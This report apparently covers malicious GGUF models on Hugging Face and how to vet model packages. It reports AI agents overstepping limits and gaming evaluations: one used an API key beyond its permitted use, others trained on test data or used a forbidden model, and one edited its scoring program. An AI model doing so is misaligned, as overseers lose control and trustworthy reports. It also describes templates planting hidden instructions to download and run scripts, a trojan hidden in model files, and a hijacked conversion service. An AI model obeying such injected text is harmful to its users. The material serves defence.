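| Account | Repositories | Downloads by November 27 | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,488 and 458 | People using Windows |
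| timdedid | 3, with identical models | 271, 136 and 75 | Agents that can run commands |

Other people have confirmed parts of this account. Hugging Face disabled the repositories, and a German journalist matched the fingerprint of one malicious file to a copy elsewhere. The description of what the malware does still depends on Düzgün's analysis.

### Mir2k's hidden program

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the new Mir2k account created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon. The attacker may have planned to fill these repositories when the real models came out and people started searching for them.

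The other two repositories contained working models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that each file also had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after the weights. A GGUF file's header specifies where the model's data ends, and inference engines ignore anything after that point, so the model worked normally and the attached program did nothing. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects a file with extra data, so safetensors files don't have this weakness.

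The attacker uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with clean templates. On November 26 they replaced the templates with versions that told the model to start every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The attacker changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. The second version searched for the model file in more places, so the attacker had probably noticed that the first would often fail.

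The program was a remote access trojan. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, it could steal passwords saved in browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes, and ending its process crashed Windows.

Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined an attached program with a template changed days later. Anyone who inspected the template in the first few days would have found nothing wrong with it.

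### timdedid's instructions to agents

The timdedid account published its three copies of a small Qwen 3 model on November 21 and 22 and aimed them at people interested in cybersecurity. When a phrase common in ordinary questions appeared, their chat templates added a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download a script and run it secretly.

This attack didn't need the user to copy anything, but it needed a model that followed its instructions and an agent with permission to run commands. The model had 1.7 billion weights, and small models are often unreliable at using tools. In laboratory tests, Fogel and colleagues' template attacks on a larger Qwen 3 model succeeded in fewer than one in five agent runs, though they used different instructions. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has publicly established what it would have done.

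### Removal and the copy on Ollama

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 28 for breaking its content policy. According to Faisal, they had 2,807 downloads in total by then, 379 more than the figure in most headlines.

On November 29, Cornelißen found that one of timdedid's models was still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. Its fingerprint matched that of the malicious file from Hugging Face. Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from other hubs or delete copies people have already downloaded.

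### Rates from one in 27 to one in 655,000

Five malicious repositories among the 226,310 that contain GGUF files is a rate of about one in 45,000. Dividing by all 3,273,389 repositories on the hub gives one in about 655,000. The first rate is fairer because most repositories on the hub contain no GGUF files, and the published accounts describe no search for malicious pickle or Python files.

The rate is higher still for the kind of model the attackers used as bait. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with similar terms. Five in 6,500 is one in 1,300. This figure is rough because the number of such models had probably grown by November and some may lack the tags.

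| What the count includes | Found | Searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe or suspicious code (Protect AI) | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 1 in 27 |
| Malicious code, including tests (Ali and Case, first scan) | 41 | 105,000 models on Hugging Face | 1 in 2,600 |
| Malicious code, including tests (Zhao and colleagues) | 91 | 705,000 models | 1 in 7,700 |
| Attacks through GGUF files (Düzgün) | 5 | 226,310 repositories | 1 in 45,000 |
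| Real malware that ran on Linux (Ali and Case, both scans) | 4 | 329,000 models on Hugging Face | 1 in 82,000 |
| Malicious GGUF templates (Hodgkinson) | 0 | 156,838 models | None found |

The two counts that leave out researchers' tests are close, even though the studies covered different formats and used different methods. The agreement may be partly luck. Düzgün's five repositories came from two people or groups, so one more active attacker could have doubled the figure. The studies also measured different things, since ModelShield checked new uploads over several months, while Düzgün counted what was online on one day.

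### Why five is not the total

Düzgün's scan could find only malicious models that were online on November 26. ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories from the ARTEX agent that JFrog discovered two days before the scan. The fake OpenAI repository had been gone since May. When a hub removes malicious models quickly, a one-day scan finds fewer than were hosted over the year.

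The search also did not cover many kinds of attack. Of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's first scan, 29 were still online in September, but none of them was a GGUF model. A backdoor trained into the weights would not appear in a template or at the end of a file. A scan also cannot detect that an attacker plans to change an uploaded model's template later, unless the file already contains something suspicious, as Mir2k's did.

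The count also depends on human judgement. An instruction to run a hidden script is plainly malicious, but one that recommends a certain product might pass as a publisher's preference. Excluding research samples by hand is sensible, but attackers can also label their own models as research.

Five is therefore a minimum for one class of attack on one day. The scans aren't enough to estimate the total, because nobody knows what share of malicious models they catch.

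### Downloads and infected computers

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and some may come from automated systems that fetch new uploads without anyone ever running them. ModelShield detected one malicious model within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads, many of them probably automated.

Düzgün treats the number of downloads as an upper limit on the number of people affected. This is usually right, but a company can download a file once and share it with a hundred employees. The count also leaves out later downloads and the copy on Ollama.

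For Mir2k, several more conditions separate a download from an infection:

infected computers = downloads × share by separate users × share with the altered template × share on Windows × share who ran the command

Only the second of these shares can be roughly estimated. The five repositories had 1,502 downloads when Düzgün scanned them on November 26 and 2,428 a day later. Local Model Watch reports that nearly all of the 926 new downloads were of Mir2k's two models, so about 1,000 of those models' 1,946 downloads came before the scan. Most of those earlier downloaders probably got the trojan without the template that activated it, because the attacker changed the template only that day. Their model would never have shown them the command, and the hidden program would stay inactive on the disk unless they downloaded the newer version or something else extracted it.

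The other shares are unknown, and the number of infections depends heavily on them. Suppose that half of the 1,946 downloads were by separate users, half of those had the altered template, and half of those were on Windows. That leaves about 243 computers. If one user in 20 ran the command, the attacker infected about 12 of them; if half did, about 120. Nobody has published a confirmed number of infections for either campaign.

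### How a low rate can still mean serious harm

In a rate per repository, a model that nobody has downloaded counts as much as one at the top of the trending list. Attackers don't need many repositories if one attracts enough people. The fake OpenAI model was one repository among millions, but it showed about 244,000 downloads. The Hacker News says that number was probably inflated.

The harm to each victim can also be large. Someone who ran Mir2k's command could lose every password saved in their browser and the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. On a developer's computer, stolen passwords might also give the attacker access to their employer's systems. The harm from that one infection could outweigh all the time other users would have spent checking their downloads.

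At a rate of one malicious repository in 45,000, a person who picks one GGUF repository at random has a 0.002% chance of getting a malicious one, while a company that automatically tests 10,000 has about a 20% chance of getting at least one. These figures assume random selection, which isn't how real users choose. The risk is lower for those who stick to well-known publishers and much higher for those who look for new uncensored models from unknown accounts.

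## How a model package can be checked before use

Each check on a model package catches only some of the faults described so far, so a user needs several. It makes sense to start with those that take seconds, because they can rule out a package before anyone downloads it.

### What the hub has already scanned

Hugging Face shows scan results next to the files on a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the antivirus program ClamAV checks every file each time a publisher changes the repository. A file with no badge has not passed. It may still be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed.

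Several other scanners add their results:

- Picklescan looks for dangerous functions in pickle files.
- Guardian, made by Protect AI, looks for attacks through pickle, Keras and other formats, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains.
- JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds inside a model file and tries to judge whether the code is malicious, which should reduce false alarms.
- VirusTotal's results have appeared on the site since October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) links each warning to a public report on the file.

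These scanners are useful against pickle attacks and known malware, but much less effective for the large GGUF files that most people run at home. Cornelißen reports that, according to Hugging Face's own documentation, the virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, which seems to conflict with the statement that it covers every file. If the limit applies, it excludes most language models, including many four-bit copies. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files while they were online, although each contained a complete Windows trojan.

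None of the scanners is known to evaluate the text that a chat template adds to a prompt, and the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed them all. JFrog lists malicious GGUF templates as a threat, but only those that try to run code on the host, and it says the only publicly known case is the old llama-cpp-python flaw. In May 2026, HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for altered tokenizers.

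A warning isn't conclusive either. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that some models Hugging Face labels "Dangerous" are harmless and that some malicious models don't have the label. Still, most popular models are available from more than one publisher, so a user who sees a warning can usually choose another copy.

### Exact versions and checksums

A program that downloads a model by name gets whatever the repository contains at that moment. Hugging Face keeps a history of every repository, and each saved change, or commit, has its own identifier. A user can get the same files every time by requesting a specific commit, which is called pinning.

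In the Mir2k attack, malicious templates replaced clean ones days after the upload. A user who had pinned the first version would have avoided the instruction that activated the trojan, but not the trojan itself, and one who pinned the model after the change would have kept the malicious version. Pinning only keeps a reviewed version in place, so every new version needs its own review.

A checksum, or fingerprint, does the same for a single file. The usual kind, SHA-256, changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Cornelißen advises teams to record the commit and the fingerprint, then share that exact file internally. If the fingerprint later doesn't match, the download was damaged or someone has replaced the file since the review.

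A checksum from the same page as the file shows only that the download arrived intact, because anyone who replaced the file would have changed the checksum too. Checksums can also identify files that researchers have already found to be malicious, even if the files have been renamed. Cornelißen used one to confirm that the timdedid file on Ollama was the malicious one.

llama.cpp comes with a tool that fingerprints each array of weights separately. This lets a user confirm that two GGUF files contain the same weights even if their templates differ. It can't match a four-bit copy to the full-precision original, because rounding has changed the numbers.

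### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a fingerprint to an identity, such as a company's account. The publisher's software fingerprints every file in the package, lists the results in a manifest and signs it. The user's software recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest and checks who signed it. The check fails if even one character of the tokenizer or chat template has changed since signing, so it covers files that the hub's scanners largely skip.

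The main tool for checking a model package is Model Signing, which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released in April 2025. It works with model files of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to verify that models are authentic and unaltered. Publishers can sign models with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an existing online login.

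The user has to know whose signature to expect. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it. An impostor can also sign a model, and the signature will be valid for the impostor's own account. Checking the signature against an identity taken from the impostor's model card therefore gives no protection.

**A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless.** The person behind Mir2k could have signed both trojans. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor, and anyone who steals a publisher's key can sign files in that publisher's name.

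Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs every version of every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, so publishers don't have to learn anything new. Holmes points to a Kubernetes tool that stops a model from starting if its signature is missing or wrong. But Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how the files were made, so users of most quantized models on Hugging Face have neither to check.

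### Comparing the template with the original maker's

If a package has no signature, a user can still compare individual parts of it with the original. The chat template is a good place to start because it is short and any instruction hidden in it is plain text. Elliott (2026) argues in *The Program You Never Read* that scanning only the weights misses the part of the file that is executed.

Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the chat templates from two GGUF files and compares their fingerprints. If the fingerprints differ, it shows the added and removed lines and calculates how similar the templates are. Comparing a file with the original would reveal any hidden instruction added to its template.

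This check would also flag every legitimate change, such as when a company adds its own system prompt or safety rules, or a volunteer repairs a template that doesn't work properly in a particular engine. Fogel and colleagues expect so many false alarms that they consider the check impractical for a whole hub, though they did not measure the rate.

The open-source tool *ggufdoctor* runs two chat templates on the same ten sample conversations and compares the resulting prompts, so it ignores cosmetic changes to the code. On September 3, 2026, its developers surveyed 400 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with at most two from each publisher.

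| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Same prompts as the original model | 159 |
| Different prompts | 26 |
| Original no longer on the hub | 59 |
| No original named | 71 |
| Original restricted by its licence | 23 |
| Original has no template | 21 |
| Not chat models | 41 |

The 26 repositories with different prompts were 14.1% of the 185 that the tool could compare, or 26.8% when weighted by downloads. The project attributes such changes to bug fixes, accidents and added support for tools, and it doesn't describe any of the 26 as an attack. If none of them is, a user who rejected every repository with a difference would wrongly reject about one in seven of those compared. Twenty of the 26 differed when the conversation included tools, so someone who only chatted with the model might never notice. One of the 26 was Qwen's own GGUF release of a small model, which didn't match Qwen's original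 even though a signature from Qwen on that release would have been valid.

The larger problem is that more than half of the repositories had no usable original to compare with. Publishers make this comparison possible by naming the source model in the metadata, but 71 had not done so.

Comparing the prompts that two templates produce can miss a trigger phrase, because the altered template produces the same prompts as the original unless a sample conversation contains the phrase. Comparing the templates' text avoids this problem, so a user should do that first and read every added line. Comparing the sample prompts then helps show whether an odd-looking change affects ordinary use.

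It is also easy to check the wrong template. According to the description of *Chat Template Editor*, a tool hosted on Hugging Face, the hub's interface returns the template from only one GGUF file in a repository, chosen arbitrarily. *ggufdoctor* avoids this by reading the start of the file being checked, which it can do without downloading the rest.

The engine may use a different template from the one in the file. Ollama, for example, replaces any template it recognises with a built-in one. According to *ggufdoctor*, Ollama's list of 37 known templates matched only one of the ten real templates in the project's test collection, so Ollama would have run the other nine as they appeared in their files. A user who has a reviewed template can give it to the engine directly, which removes any instructions hidden in the file's template, even if no one has found them.

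The tokenizer needs the same comparison with the original, entry by entry. Legitimate additions cause false alarms here too, but the text of an existing entry should almost never change.

### Scanning templates for suspicious patterns

A pattern scanner doesn't need an original file to compare against, so it can check repositories that a comparison has to skip. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for a template that goes through the messages, checks the user's text for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. These steps are common in legitimate templates but rarely appear together, especially when the added text contains a web address or an order to keep something secret. They say this scanner would have flagged both altered GGUF files in their evaluation.

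The scanner *Canary* analyses a template's structure without running it. Its developers applied it to more than 130,000 templates from about 185,000 models on Hugging Face, and it flagged 24. Twenty were written to run code through an unrestricted interpreter, and the other four were written to change the model's answers.

The developers report no false positives across many templates, but the scanner flagged only 24 files, so the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 12%. They also don't report how many malicious templates the scanner missed, which matters more to someone relying on a clean result. *Canary* describes its findings as "review prompts, not verdicts".

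Pattern matching also works better for some faults than others. The timdedid templates reacted to a phrase in the user's message, which is the kind of behaviour these scanners look for. Mir2k's templates gave the model the same instruction in every conversation, just as a legitimate template with a default system prompt does. Only the content of the instruction was wrong, and judging content is much harder to automate.

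### Rebuilding a GGUF file

Attackers can also hide things in a GGUF file outside the template. Düzgün identifies four places where data can be hidden. Real malware has used two of them, and the other two come from laboratory tests. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, examines the template and looks for data outside the areas where the weights should be, without running anything from the file.

The tool can also write a new GGUF file that contains the same weights without the hidden data. This is often better than detection alone, because a virus scanner may not recognize a compressed program, but a rebuild can leave out bytes the model never uses without identifying what they are.

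Rebuilding the file leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove a backdoor trained into them or data hidden in their low-order bits. The new file also won't match the original publisher's checksum or signature, so the user has to record a new checksum.

Düzgün excluded security tests by hand, so the scan of the hub does not measure the tool's accuracy. gguf-radar had been public for only two days when Cornelißen wrote about it. Cornelißen had not tested it and advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation. The same caution applies to other checking tools, which users also download from strangers. For example, version 0.3.0 of *ggufdoctor* has no verifiable record of where its files came from.

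### Running the model in isolation

Some faults will get past every check on the files, so the first run should be somewhere that limits the damage, such as a temporary virtual machine.

| Restriction | What it prevents | Earlier case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | Downloading more malware, sending stolen data or opening a reverse shell | The fake OpenAI repository, whose script fetched its malware from the internet |
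| No passwords, keys or personal files | Theft of anything valuable | The ARTEX agent's models, which searched for credentials |
| No permission to write outside a temporary folder | Altering other files or restarting after the test | The counterfeit Qwen2 models, whose cryptominer restarted itself |

PyTorch's restricted loader should still be used inside this environment, because isolation limits what malicious code can reach but doesn't stop it from running. An attacker might also use an unknown flaw in the virtual machine to escape it, as OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment in July 2026.

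Isolation offers little protection once something leaves the restricted environment. Mir2k's models printed a command for the user to run, and a user could have copied it from an isolated chat window into an ordinary command line. The command was meant to extract a trojan from the model file, so it would have had nothing to extract if the only copy of the file was in the virtual machine, but a different command might have worked. A user can just as easily take false answers out of isolation.

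A model that uses tools can't stay fully isolated, because it needs outside access to do its job. Holmes recommends limiting the tools it can call and the secrets available to the program around it. These limits reduce the harm an altered tokenizer can do, even if nobody has detected the alteration.

The isolated run can also test whether the model works. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship*, describe a 50-prompt test that takes five to 12 minutes on an ordinary processor. Three real models passed, and one that they broke on purpose failed. The broken model wrote fluent, predictable text with no repetition, so two of the test's three measures found nothing wrong. The third exposed it because the model got every question with a known answer wrong. Four models are too few to give an error rate, and such a test will not find a backdoor unless a question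 contains the trigger.

### One quantized model taken through every check

Suppose a programmer wants to run Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model with 30 billion weights, and finds a four-bit GGUF copy made by a volunteer. The results below are invented, but each is plausible for a popular copy.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's scans | No warnings | The file is over 15 gigabytes, so the antivirus program may not have read it |
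| Version | The programmer records the commit | Whether that version is safe |
| Checksum | Matches the one on the hub | Whether the volunteer's file was safe to begin with |
| Signature | None | Who made the file |
| Template text | Differs from Qwen's in the part that describes tools | Whether the change is a repair or an attack |
| Sample prompts | Same for ordinary chat, different when tools are present | Conversations that are not in the sample |
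| Pattern scan | Nothing suspicious | Instructions that don't fit a known pattern |
| Tokenizer | Every entry matches Qwen's | Faults in the software that loads it |
| Hidden data | None outside the weights | Anything in the weights |
| Isolated run | Correct answers and no attempts to connect to the internet | Behaviour that waits for a trigger |

Only the template check raises a warning. In *ggufdoctor*'s survey, two copies of Qwen3-Coder did differ from their original only when tools were present. The programmer reads the changed lines and finds that they put the tool descriptions in a different order. The programmer could still use Qwen's own template, but if the volunteer was fixing a bug, tool calls might fail. It is sensible to try Qwen's template first and return to the volunteer's reviewed version only if something breaks.

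After these checks, the programmer can be fairly confident that the file has no hidden program and no added instructions. They still don't know whether the weights are Qwen's, because quantization changes nearly every number and a deliberate change to a few would be hard to distinguish from rounding.

The programmer can settle that question by downloading the original weights, about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and quantizing them instead of using the volunteer's file. Or they could try to reproduce that file, as Patodiya did with five models from Ollama's library. This requires the same software and settings, and the same calibration data if the volunteer used any, which many publishers don't disclose.

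Even if the programmer makes their own copy, they still have to trust Qwen, because no current test can show that a model of this size has no backdoor. The detectors described earlier work only for certain kinds of trigger and behaviour.

### Who should do the checking

Few people will complete that list for every download, and there is no agreement about who should do it for them.

When Fogel and colleagues reported their findings, LM Studio held that users must review the models they download. llama.cpp's security policy likewise leaves isolation to the user. There is a reasonable case for this, since only the user knows whether a model will write poetry or handle a company's payments, and a legitimate custom template is not a defect that the engine's maker should block. But most users cannot read a template, let alone judge a set of weights, and many don't know that the file contains a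 program.

Fogel and colleagues argue that distributors and platform operators share the responsibility. A hub already has the copies and most of the originals, so it could compare them once for everyone. But Hugging Face decided in June 2025 that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. It had already studied template attacks in its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), which dealt with the flaw in llama-cpp-python. Warning about every changed template would annoy many honest publishers, as *ggufdoctor*'s survey shows. A hub could avoid most of that by showing users the differences without calling them dangerous.

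The people behind model signing put the first duty on publishers. In OpenSSF's account, the Google engineer Mihai Maruseac advises developers to sign a model when they train it and "verify it every time you use it". The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (March 2026), gives separate duties to those who produce models and those who use them, and sets out stages for adopting signatures. These duties suit companies better than volunteers, who get little in return for extra work. Automatic signing during upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, would remove most of that work.

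Engine makers could also add checks, because their software loads every file. GGUF engines could reject files with unexplained extra data, as the safetensors loader does. This would have exposed both Mir2k files and should inconvenience very few honest publishers. When a template differs from the original, an engine could also show it to the user and ask before running it, though users often approve such requests without reading them.

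It seems best to assign each check to whoever can do it most easily. Hubs are best placed to compare files with their originals, and engines are best placed to reject malformed files. Publishers can name their sources and sign their work with little effort if the upload tool does both for them. Users would still have to decide for themselves what the model may access.

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, may soon belong to NVIDIA, which already signs models. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) reported on September 3, 2026 that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. In its announcement, NVIDIA promises to keep the hub open to all developers and to help improve its safety, but does not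 commit to signing the models on it.

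## What an agent that manages other models should distrust

AI agents increasingly manage other models. A managing agent selects, downloads, converts, tests, trains or deploys models, usually for a person who sets the goal and looks at the result. It handles the same files as a human user but is prone to different mistakes.

### What managing agents do now

Ordinary coding agents can already do this work. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a skill that lets agents such as Claude Code train models on rented hardware. The user names a model and a dataset in one sentence. The agent checks the data, picks the hardware, shows its settings and the estimated cost, and submits the job once the user approves. The example run cost about 30 cents. The agent can also convert the result to GGUF, and it publishes the finished model on the hub using a token with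 write access to the user's account. Anthropic's page for a plugin with such skills, *Hugging Face Skills*, lists 34,575 installations.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to train other models. The agents worked in teams of five to mitigate ten alignment failures, such as deception, in open models with two to seven billion weights. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it for scoring. Together, the agents produced 1,601 methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

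Agents are also getting better at training models without help. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours, one GPU and internet access to turn small base models into useful assistants. In March 2026, the best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the makers' own versions. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% with one of those base models, compared with 44.8% for the maker's version.

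### How an agent's position differs from a person's

A managing agent can read a long chat template or a folder of Python files in seconds, so it could carry out checks that few human users have the time or knowledge for. But reading a package also exposes the agent to prompt injection. It may treat a command in a model card as the next step of its job, whereas a person would know that a stranger wants them to run something.

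The wording of a model card may also sway an agent's choice of model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The warning is about tools, but a model card is also a description that a stranger wrote to attract users.

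Agents often hold credentials too. This exposes them to what the guidance calls the "confused deputy" pattern, where someone with few permissions gets a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. In the guidance's example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments with the agent's access. The payments appear in the logs as the trusted agent's actions, which delays detection. A malicious model package could let an attacker misuse an agent's access in the same way.

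Speed makes each mistake larger. An agent working through 500 models can apply one bad rule to all of them before anyone looks.

An agent can also lose track of its own instructions. Rank and colleagues gave agents an OpenAI key and told them to use it only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, an agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. At about hour seven, after several training attempts had failed, it used the key to generate the data anyway. The researchers think the rule had dropped out of the agent's context. It is therefore safer to enforce a credential's limits in the system that issues it than to state them in the agent's prompt.

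### The conversion service of 2024

Hugging Face's service for converting pickle files to safetensors was an early example of this danger, though it was a much simpler program than today's agents. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service loaded and converted the model, and an official bot then proposed the new file to the repository's owner.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (February 2024) showed that the conversion service loaded the files it converted with PyTorch's unrestricted loader. The researchers built a malicious copy of a well-known image model and tried it on their own copy of the service. The converter rejected it at first because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. But this check ran after the malicious code and in the same program, so the code could switch it off. The researchers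 then put the model through the live service, and its bot proposed the change as usual.

The token that let the bot propose changes across the hub was in the same container as the code that loaded strangers' models. HiddenLayer confirmed that code in the container could contact an outside server, so an attacker could have stolen the token, though the researchers did not. They used only an imitation of the service to test whether an attacker could also tamper with models that later users submitted.

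Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, including changes accepted by Microsoft and Google. Google had accepted one of its proposals for an image model with over 3.8 million downloads in a month, and rejected another to edit the model card. These figures show how far an attack could have spread, but they aren't evidence that one happened, and HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model.

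HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close or protect the service, but HiddenLayer's report does not describe a fix. PyTorch has since made its restricted loader the default, which would stop this method on an up-to-date converter unless someone had turned the restriction off. The underlying mistake, processing strangers' files where credentials are within reach, is harder to eliminate. In July 2026 an attacker again ran code on a server that processed such files, this time in Hugging Face's dataset system, and collected credentials from it. A managing agent has the same weakness if it loads a model in the environment that holds its publishing token.

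### Selecting and downloading a package

An agent choosing a model should treat everything in the model card as an unverified claim. It needs a few facts, such as the licence, size, file format and name of the original model. A separate program with no tools or credentials could read the card and return only those facts in a fixed form, so that an instruction to run a script never reaches the agent that could run it. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on model cards.

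Adding a warning to the agent's prompt is easier but may interfere with the agent's ordinary work. In tests by Fogel and colleagues, the warning that weakened template attacks on a Mistral-based agent also stopped that agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

An agent can use reported scores to draw up a shortlist, but it should rerun the tests before relying on those scores. It should also distrust the winner's score in its own comparisons. Chen and colleagues point out that their best result came from about 150 scored methods, so luck had probably raised it. The same applies to an agent that tests 150 community models and keeps the best one. Retesting only the winner on new questions gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

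NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which security agencies from several governments support, advises organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it. For an agent, that means requesting one exact commit, recording a checksum for each file, and storing the files where nothing will load them automatically. The guidance also recommends a separate, isolated system for outside datasets. This matters for managing agents because they often download training data along with models, and the July 2026 attack came through a dataset.

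### Loading and converting it

The agent should refuse remote code by default, whether the request to enable it comes from the card, the example code or an error message. Error messages need particular care because agents are good at getting past them. In one of Rank and colleagues' runs, a newly trained model would not load because a settings file was missing. The agent worked out why and fetched the file from the base model's repository. That persistence is useful, but when a safety restriction causes an error, the quickest fix is often to turn the restriction off. It is safer to run the loader in an environment where the agent can't enable remote code.

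The agent should also have an ordinary program check the template and tokenizer first. If the files match the original maker's, the agent doesn't need to read them. If they differ, it can examine the changed lines, but those lines may contain instructions written for it. The timdedid templates that Düzgün found were aimed at agents that can run commands. Using the maker's own template usually avoids the problem. An agent that plans to fine-tune a model should check the tokenizer before training, because the fine-tuned model will inherit any fault in it.

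Converting an untrusted model file needs two separate programs. The first loads the file and has no credentials or network access. The second can publish, but it never loads the original and accepts only a converted file that it has checked itself. In HiddenLayer's attack, the size check failed because it ran inside the program that had loaded the malicious model.

### Why an evaluation can pass a backdoored model

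An evaluation shows how a model behaves on the inputs in the test. If a fraction p of messages contains a backdoor's trigger, the chance that a test of n messages includes the trigger at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Chen and colleagues used 700 questions to check that training had not damaged a model's general abilities. If one message in 100,000 contained a trigger, a test of that size would have about a 0.7% chance of including it, and would need about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance. Even if the trigger appeared once in the 700 questions, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.14 percentage points. A company that handled 50,000 customer messages a day would receive the trigger about once every two days.

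The formula also makes the test look better than it is, because it assumes that test questions resemble real messages. A trigger that is common in an attacker's target industry may never appear in a public benchmark. Models may also behave differently during evaluation, according to the six agencies' guidance.

Small changes in ability are also hard to detect. The check used by Chen and colleagues could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. On five of the ten failures, the best method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed the check. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't prove that nothing changed.

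Testing is still worthwhile because it catches broken and unsuitable models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists performance testing among the additions in the March 2026 revision of the guidance that NCSC-NZ also publishes.

Anyone who receives a score from a managing agent should ask how the agent got it. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases in which agents had trained on test data or used a forbidden model. The agent with the best overall score accounted for 12 of those cases in its 84 runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, one agent edited the scoring program to raise its own score.

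Chen and colleagues therefore had a separate evaluator score the models their agents trained, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading the hidden test data. Their monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, though it may have missed others. None of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 of those cases, the agent had only resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score.

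### Testing the package that will run

A score applies only to the combination of files and software that produced it. Chen and colleagues measured general knowledge with a benchmark's standard method, which gives the model plain questions without its chat template, so no change to the template, however harmful, could affect the score. Rank and colleagues used the template in every test, which is closer to how people use a chat model.

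A package can easily change between testing and deployment without anyone intending harm. An agent might test the full-precision model and deploy a four-bit copy, or test one version and let the server download a newer one by name. The inference engine might also substitute its own template. Attackers can exploit these gaps, as the person behind Mir2k did by changing the templates after the upload.

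The agent should therefore test the final package, after all conversion and compression, in the engine that will run it. Chen and colleagues applied a similar rule to code. Each approval covered one exact version, any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator scored only approved versions. A deployment system could do the same for model packages by rejecting any file whose checksum is missing from the test record. A signature on that record would show who approved it.

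### The deployed model's answers and tool calls

A managed model's answers are untrusted text, even after the model has passed every test. This matters most when the managing agent reads those answers to grade them. An agent with access to a command line might have run the command that Mir2k's models printed. Chen and colleagues designed their evaluator to return only scores so that the test questions stayed hidden, but this would also keep a malicious model's output away from an agent with credentials.

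A separate program should compare each tool call with a list of permitted tools, addresses and files just before the call runs. Divyanshu showed that an altered tokenizer can change a call after the model has chosen it, so asking the model which call it chose is no safeguard. Checking permissions only at start-up is not enough either because, according to the six agencies' guidance, an attacker who takes over a component later can keep using the old approval.

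### One community model from request to deployment

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a small community model that can draft replies to customers, test it and put it on an internal server. The agent shortlists three. The model with the highest reported score needs remote code, so the agent rejects it and records why. It chooses a volunteer's four-bit GGUF copy of another model and finds that the copy's template has two lines that the original lacks. The agent replaces the copy's template with the original, then runs its tests.

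| Stage | What the agent may decide | What needs a person's approval | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Which models to shortlist or reject | Any model that needs remote code or an unrestricted loader | Sources consulted and reasons for each choice |
| Download | Fetching one exact version into isolated storage | Using a site that is not on the permitted list | Commit and checksum of every file |
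| Load and convert | Running the model without credentials or a network; using the maker's template | Keeping a template or tokenizer with unexplained changes | Differences from the original, software versions and settings |
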